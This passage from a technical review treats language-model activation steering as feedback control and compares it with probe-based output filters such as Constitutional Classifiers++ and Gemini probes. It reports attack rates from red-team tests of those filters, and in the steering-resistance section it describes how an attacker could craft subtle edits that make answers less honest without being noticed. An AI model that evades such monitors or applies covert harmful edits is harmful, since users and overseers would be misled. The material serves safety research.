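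Reusing Jacobians is safe only if they are similar across texts. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured the similarity of 50 Jacobians at each layer on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts on one subject, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The linear model is therefore a rough approximation in the middle layers.

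The controller then minimizes a quadratic cost, summed over the layers:

δzᵀQδz + uᵀRu

Q sets the price of being off target, and R sets the price of a large edit. Working backwards from the last layer gives a gain matrix K_k for each layer, and the edit is

u_k = (β*_k − v_kᵀz_k) K_k v_k

The bracketed term is the error at layer k. The setpoint β*_k is a chosen strength λ times the length of the difference-of-means vector at that layer. The product K_k v_k can point in a different direction from v_k, because the calculation accounts for how the next layers will transform the edit.

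Suppose again that each activation is one number, that every layer passes an error on unchanged, and that three edits remain. If Q = R = 1, the gains are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.50, and an error of 1 falls to 0.38, 0.15 and then 0.08. If the penalty on edits is nine times as large (R = 9), the gains are 0.22, 0.17 and 0.10, and the error falls only to 0.58 after all three edits. The first gain is the largest because an error left at an early layer is penalized again at every later layer.

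The accompanying theorem limits how far the activation can stray from the reference:

‖δz_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_{k,1}‖ ‖δz₁‖ + Σ ‖Φ_{k,i+1}‖ (‖ε_i‖ + ½ L_i ‖δz_i‖²)

The sum runs over the layers before k. Each Φ is a product of the controlled layers' matrices, A − K, and describes how much of an earlier error remains at layer k. The term ε_i is the mismatch between the reference and what the layer produces, and L_i measures how strongly the layer curves away from its linear model. The bound stays small if the controlled layers shrink errors fast enough. Otherwise, it still holds but may be too loose to be useful.

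Even within one token, the theorem applies only if the layers are smooth and L_i is known, and the researchers estimated L_i from samples. The bound held in the ten runs they tested on Gemma 2 2B, but this doesn't guarantee that it holds for other inputs. The theorem also covers a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the reference, whereas the steering rule responds only to the reading along v_k.

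Skifstad and colleagues leave later tokens out of the planning, and neither the cost function nor the bound has a term for them. The software applies the rule again at every token, so it still responds to the text so far.

The results are strong on short tests. The table gives the share of toxic continuations, then perplexity. The third column shows Nguyen and colleagues' PID method, and the fourth shows Skifstad and colleagues' version, which takes readings while the model generates text.

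| Model | No steering | PID, fixed vectors | PID, live readings | Linear optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16%, 8.95 | 0.86%, 8.20 | 0.80%, 11.68 | 0.18%, 12.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14%, 6.74 | 0.70%, 7.59 | 0.66%, 8.10 | 0.12%, 8.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26%, 8.30 | 3.52%, 8.99 | 0.60%, 8.17 | 0.12%, 9.01 |

In Qwen, steering with fixed vectors did not reduce toxicity, while steering with live readings cut it by about four-fifths. This favours feedback during generation, although the live version also used a different setpoint. Linear optimal control gave the lowest toxicity in all three models, but perplexity in Gemma rose by more than a third.

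The method also raised scores on TruthfulQA. In Qwen2.5-32B, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55.3 to 84.7, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. Llama 3 8B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA with no loss on MMLU.

### Keeping activations in an allowed region

Both methods so far push a reading towards a target. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024), first released as *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, instead defines a range of acceptable readings and makes the smallest edit to the activation that brings its reading into that range.

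For each layer, they train a linear probe that predicts a score, such as the probability that a text is toxic. The probe computes ν(Wᵀx), where x is the activation, W is a vector of weights and ν turns the result into a probability. If the score is already in the allowed range, nothing changes. If it is above the upper limit α, the edit is

θ = [ν⁻¹(α) − Wᵀx] W / ‖W‖²

and a score below the lower limit gets the same correction with that limit in place of α. Take the earlier activation (2, 1), with W = (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 2, which corresponds to a toxicity probability of 88%. A limit of 10% corresponds to a reading of −2.2, so the edit subtracts 4.2W and the probe's score lands exactly on 10%. Lu and colleagues' activation capping has the same form with only one limit.

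The edit guarantees that the probe's score at that layer is within the range. This guarantee is exact and holds for any activation because it follows from simple algebra. But it covers only the probe's score at one layer for one token, and the probes were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and 80% for sentiment.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also give a condition under which controlling the activation would also control the output. The probe's score for every possible activation would have to equal the score from running the remaining layers and rating the result. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. Even if it did, the remaining layers produce only one token, so the condition would not extend to a long text.

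An experiment on unfamiliar inputs shows how much the two kinds of control can differ. The researchers steered three models from English to Spanish, with the same algebraic guarantee in every case, and had a classifier estimate the probability that the output was Spanish. For Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.91 on text like the probes' training data, 0.61 on parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on computer code. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the average stayed at 0.89 or higher on all the inputs.

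Outputs were at most 100 new tokens long. The method worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property. Gemma, for example, needed several tokens to switch out of English. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore recommend the method more for preventing unwanted properties than for correcting them.

### Learning the value of a hidden state

A controller that aims to improve a whole reply needs some estimate of how the reply will turn out. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RE-Control, which trains a small network to estimate the value of the model's internal state, meaning the expected reward for the finished reply.

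The training rule is the Bellman equation, which ties the value at each token to the value at the next:

- V(sₜ) = the expected V(sₜ₊₁), if the text continues
- V(sₜ) = r, the reward for the whole reply, if the text ends

If half the continuations from some point earn a reward of 1 and the other half earn 0, the value there is 0.5. Once the model generates a word that leads mostly to continuations that earn 1, the value rises, even though the reward arrives only at the end.

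During the writing, the software computes which small change to the current state would raise the value fastest and takes several steps in that direction:

u ← u + α ∇V(s + u)

A small step size α and a limited number of steps keep the edited state close to the original. In theory the state includes all the cached keys and values, but in the experiments Kong and colleagues edited only the output of the last layer. The model does not use that activation when computing later tokens, so the edit can affect later text only by changing which words the model outputs.

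In tests with Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, GPT-4 preferred the steered replies to the dataset's preferred replies 75.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% without steering and 64.3% with a fixed steering vector. Gathering the training data can take a lot of resources. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) notes that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts from one dataset to train its value network.

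*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) also trains the network to rank a preferred reply above a rejected one. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the win rate rose only slightly, for example from 60.9% to 61.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from Reddit. In tests of edit size, the average reward was highest at a step size of 0.5 and 100 steps, and larger values of either lowered it. If the value network were accurate, replies would keep improving as the value rose, so its estimates probably become unreliable once edits move the state away from normal activations.

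RE-Control is the only activation method here whose objective extends to the end of the text, but no theorem guarantees that it achieves that objective. The network learns the value of continuing without steering, but in use the software also edits every later token. Ashrafi and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts and expect that long texts may need changes to the method.

### Planning over a short horizon

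Estimating the final reward gets harder as the text gets longer, because a single score at the end has to be traced back to thousands of word choices. Receding-horizon control, or model predictive control, avoids some of this difficulty by planning only a few steps ahead. The controller tries several continuations, keeps the beginning of the best one, and plans again from there.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, adapt this to writing. Let sₜ be the text so far, let a be a piece of text such as a sentence, and let R be a score for adding it. With a horizon of H pieces, the controller looks for the plan that maximizes

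R(sₜ, aₜ) + R(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + R(sₜ₊ₕ₋₁, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

Suppose one opening sentence scores 5, and the best two sentences to follow it score 1 each. Another opening scores 4, and the best two sentences to follow it score 5 and 4. A controller that looks one sentence ahead picks the first opening. A controller with a horizon of three sentences compares totals of 7 and 13, so it picks the second. It then keeps that opening and plans the following sentences again, now looking one sentence further.

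Wang and colleagues change the usual scheme because good stopping points in a text are hard to know in advance. Their method generates full candidates, stores the pieces that score above a threshold, and has the model write new candidates guided by those pieces. A piece can be a translated sentence or a fix that makes a program pass one more test. The method improved Llama 3.1 8B on document-level translation, long replies and programming problems.

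This controller acts on text rather than activations. That makes prediction easy, since adding a sentence to a text has a known result, and the language model proposes the candidates. The formula guarantees only that the chosen plan is the best of those the controller tried, according to R and within the horizon. A plan can score well for three sentences and still lead to a contradiction in the tenth. Engineers usually address this by adding a condition or a score for each plan's final state, and a value network like RE-Control's could in principle provide one.

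An activation version would replace candidate sentences with candidate edits at a planning point. It would need five things.

1. A short list of edits to compare, including no edit. For a couplet, each could be the vector for a different rhyme.
2. A saved copy of the cache from before the edit. Without it, altered keys and values from a rejected edit could affect the next attempt.
3. A way to predict each edit's result. The simplest is to let the model write on for H tokens, several times per edit if it picks words at random.
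4. A horizon long enough to include the planned word. In a typical couplet, a five-token horizon from the newline would end before the rhyme.
5. A score for the resulting text that does not rely on the steering direction.

Trial runs would take considerable computation. Comparing eight edits, with four samples of 40 tokens each, takes 1,280 tokens. If the controller then commits to 20 tokens, it has generated 64 trial tokens for each one it keeps. Planning only at the few confirmed planning points would reduce this. A linear model like that of Skifstad and colleagues would need less computation than trial runs, but it describes layers and would first have to be extended to later tokens and to the random choice of words.

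### Stability across layers and across tokens

A controller can be stable across layers while the text it steers gets steadily worse. For each token, the activation passes through a fixed number of layers, and the model then adds a token to the text. An error too small to matter in one pass can therefore change the input to every later pass.

Suppose d measures how far the text has departed from what a developer wants, and 98% of d carries over at each new token. The departure also causes an error of size d in the activation. A layer-wise controller lets a fraction c of that error through to the last layer, and half of what gets through adds to the departure in the text. Each token therefore multiplies d by 0.98 + 0.5c.

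| Fraction let through, c | Factor per token | d after 1,000 tokens, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| 0.06 | 1.01 | about 21,000 |

Both controllers remove at least 94% of the error between the first layer and the last, and both would pass a test of stability across layers, but only the first is stable across tokens. This simple rule allows drift without limit, which could not happen in a real text. But the sign of the drift depends on the values 0.98 and one-half, and neither appears in the theorems about PID steering, linear optimal control or LiSeCo.

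A layer also responds differently with a thousand tokens in the cache than with ten, and differently again if those tokens were steered. Skifstad and colleagues' comparison of Jacobians from different prompts is some evidence that moderate changes of context do little harm. It doesn't settle whether gains computed from short examples still suit a long text generated under steering.

A guarantee for long texts would have to cover the step from one token to the next, including random sampling and the growing cache. The CLABS theorem describes that step, but it replaces the model with a one-line equation for a single measured value.

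## Whether errors grow or die out over a long text

In the previous section's example, each token multiplied the text's departure from its intended course by a fixed factor. As an equation, this is

d(t+1) = λ d(t)

where d(t) is the deviation at token t and λ is the factor. At λ = 0.98, a deviation halves every 34 tokens and shrinks to about 2% after 200. At λ = 1.02, it doubles every 35 tokens and is about 52 times as large after 200. The two values are hard to tell apart over a sentence, but they lead to opposite results over a page.

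If every token also adds a small new error w, the deviation at λ = 0.98 builds up to w / (1 − 0.98), or 50w. A controller that lowers λ to 0.9 reduces this to 10w.

### Why text has no single λ

In dynamical systems theory, the average of ln λ over many steps is called a Lyapunov exponent. It is positive if deviations grow and negative if they shrink. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists measuring this exponent over a model's generated tokens as an open problem.

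Related experiments suggest that a single value of λ would describe text poorly. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and followed the activations as the model wrote its answer. The distance between the runs grew in sudden jumps and stayed within a limited range. Token choice would explain the jumps. While two runs choose the same tokens, they differ only in their activations, and a small difference can fade. Once one token differs, each run continues from a different text. λ can be near or below 1 for most tokens and very large at a few. A jump is not necessarily an error, since two differently worded answers can both be right.

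Steering can change λ. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the jumps by feeding a model the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings instead of one chosen token. Jones varied the strength of a steering vector for philosophical text and the temperature, which sets how evenly probability spreads over the possible tokens. In one range of settings for the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the vector was only 6% to 8% as long as a typical activation, about 30% of the settings produced chaos, in which small differences grow, and most of the others produced a repeating loop of text. Most of the growth that steering added came from the last step, where probability is divided among the most likely next tokens. Jones notes that ordinary generation, with sampled tokens and a growing text, is a different system. The boundaries between chaos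 and repetition would not carry over to it, but a controller's designer should not assume that λ stays the same when the steering strength changes.

### The cost of unfamiliar states

Research on imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert such as a driver, gives limits on how much damage early errors can do. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied a learner that trains only on situations the expert encounters. A mistake can lead it into a situation it has never seen, where it may make more mistakes. A language model trained on human text faces a similar problem when it has to continue its own text.

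If a learner errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, and each of T steps has a loss of at most 1, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Informally, the learner makes a first mistake with probability at most Tε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give a smaller upper limit, uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. u is a small constant if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if a mistake is irreversible, which makes the limit T²ε again.

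Take ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000.

- Without training on its own mistakes, the learner's extra cost can reach 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100.
- With the same error rate in its own situations and u = 1, it is at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1.
- If each mistake can cost five steps, so that u = 5, it is at most 0.5.

These are worst cases, but Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem that comes close to the first one. The expected number of mistakes there is

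T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε + 1/2

which gives about 47 for the same values. The formula matches a chain of yes-or-no values in which each token should repeat the one before. One slip makes every later value wrong until another slip reverses it. The chance of no slip in 1,000 tokens is still 90%, so nearly all of the expected mistakes fall in the other 10% of runs, at an average of almost 500 each. A test on a few dozen texts could easily miss how bad the rare failures are.

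Ross and colleagues developed DAgger so that the learner's error rate in training would also hold in the situations it reaches by its own actions. The learner acts, the expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected so far. A steering controller has a similar weakness, because its probe and its vector usually come from unsteered text. A similar remedy would be to collect text written under steering, have a person or a separate model label it, and refit the probe. The theorem would not automatically cover this remedy, because nobody can act as the expert and supply the correct activation.

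### Do errors have to compound exponentially?

In a well-known argument against language models, the AI researcher Yann LeCun claimed in 2023 that long outputs are bound to fail. If each token is wrong with probability e, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance falls to 37% after 100 tokens.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, that every token is equally risky and that the model can't repair a mistake. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. A wrong name or a wrong turn in an argument can derail the text, while an odd choice of synonym usually does not. They therefore use two error rates, one for k key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

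P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The table compares the two arguments. The single error rate is 0.1%. The other rows use error rates of 1% for key tokens and 0.001% for the rest.

| Assumption | Correct after 1,000 tokens | Correct after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One error rate | 37% | 0.005% |
| Key tokens are always 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% |
| Key tokens stop increasing at 90 | 40% | 37% |

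If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially as the text grows, even when key tokens are treated separately from the rest. The reply works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They call their account a synthesis of other people's results and have not fitted it to a benchmark.

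If a few tokens decide most of the outcome, correcting only those could be enough. But Arbuzov and colleagues do not test whether these key tokens, which depend on earlier text, are also planning points, which affect later text.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to argue for optimism. With a constant accuracy p at each step and no repairs, a model reaches a success rate s on tasks of length

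H = ln s / ln p

At a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, the model completes 69 steps without error half of the time. At p = 0.999, it completes 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it complete a task ten times as long. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, which it did not in the experiments.

### How earlier mistakes affect later ones

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models execute a task that requires no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost always right on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models when answering directly, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

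The accuracy of individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before, so carrying forward a wrong total can't explain the drop. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. With a clean history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but they became less accurate as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were not immune to it.

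Models that reason before answering did much better. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn at 80% accuracy. The large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 completed no more than six additions without reasoning, while GPT-5 completed 2,176 with it and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. These are 2025 models, so the numbers are best used to compare methods.

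Reasoning does not protect against every kind of error in the text. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check these solutions first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On hard science questions, a single wrong solution lowered the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 58% to 36%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers tested only on competition mathematics, lost at most about six points with one wrong solution.

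Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove its effect. In a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24, the new solutions were structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent answers rose.

The two studies differ in what the earlier mistake could influence. In the running-total task, the model can do the next addition without consulting its old answers, and Sinha and colleagues found that its reasoning did not refer back to them. When the model has a wrong draft of the same problem, it can follow the draft's whole line of argument. A long report is more like the second case, since each section relies on earlier claims.

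Mistakes can also spread by repetition. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers, and the models became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even incorrect ones. Each question had only a few wrong options, so some of this repetition would occur by chance.

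### When models recover

A single disruption to a model's reasoning often has little effect on its final answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted the reasoning of nine open models at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. They inserted a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters or an unrelated passage, among other changes, and generated eight separate continuations from each altered text. In most settings, the majority of the eight continuations reached the correct answer for nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and early disruptions did more damage than late ones.

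The test favoured recovery because it used only problems that all nine models had already solved and usually altered just one step. Recovering from noise or a false step sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long.

Phrases of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were important to these recoveries. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning, keeping its content but removing much of the doubt, accuracy fell. Vitenko's edits, which discourage rechecking to save tokens, may therefore also weaken a model's ability to recover.

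A longer context may also make models less able to recover from errors. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a long unrelated input made models less likely to start another check of their work. Inserting an instruction to check everything again helped, but it helped more without the extra input, even though the reasoning up to that point was identical.

Mistakes often persist in the work of agents, which carry out tasks through a series of tool calls. According to *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and corrected only some of them. In 72% of the failed runs traced in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

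The chance that a text stays correct therefore need not fall exponentially with its length, but models do not reliably recover once a mistake has shaped the later argument. This favours controllers that act before the mistake appears or delete it afterwards. It may also explain the earlier result on TruthfulQA, where steering after a probe detected an untruthful answer helped only if the model rewrote its last ten tokens.

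### An edit that reverses direction

A controller can only reduce errors if its edit still has the intended effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li et al., 2026) found that an edit's effect can change within a single conversation. The experiments mainly used Gemma-3-27B, the model in which the newline is a planning point for rhymes.

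They first fitted a probe that separates correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then replayed conversations as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. Afterwards, the probe still placed answers to general science questions on the correct side. For questions about chakras, it reversed the order and placed false answers on the "factual" side. The model's own accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero.

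In a separate steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Steering along this direction in an empty context made "yes" more likely, as intended. The same edit made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation, but "yes" more likely after a conversation about the model's consciousness. The effect of steering can therefore reverse, but two conversations are too few to tell how often this happens.

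A reversal is especially dangerous in a feedback loop. Suppose deviations shrink naturally at λ = 0.98 and a proportional controller removes another tenth of the deviation at each token. The equation becomes

d(t+1) = (0.98 − 0.1) d(t) = 0.88 d(t)

After 50 tokens, only 0.2% of the deviation remains, compared with 36% without steering. If the edit has the opposite effect, the minus sign becomes a plus:

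d(t+1) = (0.98 + 0.1) d(t) = 1.08 d(t)

The deviation is then 47 times as large after 50 tokens. As it grows, the controller makes stronger edits, and each edit increases the deviation further. Raising the gain speeds up the growth. Even a controller that normally removes just over 2% of the deviation per token would cancel the text's natural recovery.

A fixed edit with a reversed effect does limited damage by comparison. If it adds 0.1 in the wrong direction at every token, the deviation levels off at 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. A real controller usually has a maximum strength, so its error would also stop growing, but only after the controller had reached full strength in the wrong direction.

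The calculation assumes that the sensor still measures the text correctly. If the controller reads and edits along the same direction, the meaning of the reading and the effect of the edit may reverse together. Suppose a reading of +1 used to accompany true answers and now accompanies false ones. The loop can stay stable and hold the reading at +1 while the text becomes less truthful. Lampinen and colleagues observed reversals in both a probe and a steering edit, but the two used directions from different tokens, so their experiments do not show how often both reverse together.

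Testing the controller on general questions would have missed the problem because the probe kept working on those. A better check uses questions about the current subject, compares short continuations with and without the edit, and has a separate model judge them. If the edit moves the text the wrong way, the controller should stop instead of reversing the edit's sign, because the effect can change again. In a scripted argument between two assistants about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the role the model was playing. After the chakra conversation, one exchange in which the assistant criticized its earlier answers moved the probe's readings partway back.

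### When the model restarts its answer

A model may also resist an edit that is still active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a model drifts off topic under steering, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and starts again. The paper calls this endogenous steering resistance. It differs from the absorption of small edits in factual recall, which happens between layers and leaves no trace in the text.

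The researchers asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain 38 ordinary subjects, such as how to calculate probability. At every generated token, they added a feature unrelated to the question. They set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the replies and counted a new attempt only if the text explicitly started over.

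In one example, steering Llama-3.3-70B with a feature for body positions made it explain probability through standing and sitting. The model then apologized and gave a mostly correct explanation, and its score rose from 0 to 75. The second attempt still included an irrelevant law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all replies. The other four models improved their answers this way in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 trials across the models. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest model, but its training also differed from that of the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

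To look for a cause of the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features whose activity differed between replies that matched their question and replies taken from another question. Removing all 26 reduced the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random, equally active features did not have this effect. On 20 new questions, removing the selected features cut successful restarts by 30–45%. The features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts do not depend on them. Only about half were more active in off-topic text, so they do not form a simple detector of it.

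A further test suggests that the model restarts mainly because of the text already in the reply. The researchers copied the beginnings of steered, off-topic replies into new runs without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

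It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under steering, replies written from scratch scored 8.7 on average, those that continued an unsteered, on-topic passage scored 30.4, and those that continued the model's own correction scored 54.5. The recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from other computation inside the model.

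Prompting had a much larger effect than removing features. An instruction to stop and return to the subject after drifting raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The training examples did not involve active steering, so a different method might do better.

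This resistance is still a weak defence against harmful edits. Even with the instruction, the model failed to recover in about 85% of replies. The off-topic text also gave it an obvious cue. An attacker could choose an edit that keeps the answer on topic but changes a few facts or makes it slightly less honest. If the visible text triggers restarts, such an edit would probably cause few of them.

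By the same reasoning, an edit that makes a reply more honest or compassionate while keeping it relevant should seldom cause a restart. A restart is more likely when the edit openly conflicts with the user's request, as an edit towards refusal may. The restart could then bring back the content that the controller was meant to prevent, and a feedback loop would respond with more steering. McKenzie and colleagues did not test edits towards honesty, refusal or harmful content, so it is uncertain whether restarts would block harmful steering more than they interfere with helpful steering.

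### Signs that a correction is failing

A developer rarely knows λ or the current effect of an edit, but can watch for signs of failure while the model writes. None of the following signs is conclusive alone.

| Sign | What to measure | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating over- and under-correction | Whether the error keeps changing sign in a regular pattern | The gain is too high, or the effect arrives late |
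| Repetition | The share of repeated three- or four-word sequences, compared with unsteered text | The edit is too strong, or the text is stuck in a loop |
| Rising edit rate | The share of tokens edited, or the average strength, in each successive passage | The edit has lost its effect or reversed, or the text has become harder to control |
| The sensor improves but the text does not | The reading beside a separate judge's score | The reading no longer matches the property, or the edit changes only the reading |

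Averages can hide the first problem. In the earlier CLABS example with a high gain, the average score was close to the setpoint, and the swing was visible only in the sequence of errors. An alternating error can still be shrinking, so the developer should also check whether the swings get smaller.

Repetition can be a sign of too much stability. In the loops that Jones studied, small differences died out precisely where the text settled into a repeating cycle. A controller might therefore pass a mathematical stability test and still produce useless text. Strong edits also make text less coherent without always making it repetitive, so counting repeated phrases cannot replace reading the text.

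When the edit rate rises, increasing the gain may be the wrong response. The developer can first save the text and cache, then generate a short continuation without steering. If the text improves, the edits were probably causing the problem. If it gets worse in the same way, the cause may be a change of subject or a mistake already in the text.

Detecting the last sign requires a measurement that does not share the steering direction, such as a fact-check of each finished paragraph. An experiment with agents shows how an apparent improvement can do harm. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value and let other models continue the task. When the researchers changed the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in place, the share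 of remaining items that the next model got right fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the mistake raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of equal length.

The experiment changed text instead of activations, but its result also applies to a controller that deletes and rewrites a passage. Going back removes the words, and restoring the saved cache removes the altered keys and values, but neither undoes an email the agent has sent or a change it has made to a database. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs, and restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In the other 60, the controller would also have had to repair something outside the text or leave a truthful record of what went wrong.

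## Compared with filtering the output

A steering edit changes what a model computes, and so what it writes next, while an output filter only decides whether the text reaches its reader. Some filters read the model's activations, as a steering controller does, but use them just to block or flag text. These filters show how useful it is to read activations without editing them.

### Where the check happens

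The simplest filter holds back the reply until the model finishes, gives the whole text to a classifier, and releases it only if the harm score is below a threshold. The classifier can compare any part of the text with any other, but the reader has to wait.

Most chat services display text while the model writes, so their filters have to check unfinished text. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) checks each new token and stops the reply once the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset limit. However, a single token carries little meaning, and according to *SentGuard* (2026), checking token by token makes decisions unstable and causes frequent false alarms. Its filter collects tokens until a sentence is complete, checks the sentence while the model keeps writing, and releases it only if it passes.

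Streaming filters also work without the rest of the reply. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this makes them block sensitive but harmless replies and weakens them against deliberate misuse. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial text are, so it can stop the reply before any violation appears. This filter stopped more replies in time than a comparable one trained to find where the harm begins. But a forecast is only a probability, so if 30% of the continuations from some point are harmful, stopping there blocks a harmless reply 70% of the time.

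A filter that reads activations uses values the model has already computed. At each token, a probe turns the activations into a score, and a score above a threshold stops the reply or sends it to a slower check. The filter doesn't change the activations, so if the score stays below the threshold, the text is the same as it would have been without the probe.

### Filters built for live services

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what a model may and may not help with. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

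Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which works in three steps.

1. A linear probe scores the model's activations at every token and keeps a running average.
2. If the average passes a threshold, the software sends the prompt and the reply so far to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The software combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

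The probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate filter needs about 8 billion.

The table compares this system with three earlier designs. Testers measured robustness by trying to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it extracted answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

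| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found per million attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are clear. The evidence on robustness is more limited, because the four rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. The refusal figures include queries that the filter was right to block, so the rate of false refusals is even lower.

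Google has also deployed probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Their two-stage version accepts prompts with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. These probes were applied only to the user's prompt, so the results provide little evidence on whether probes can catch a model that goes wrong while writing.

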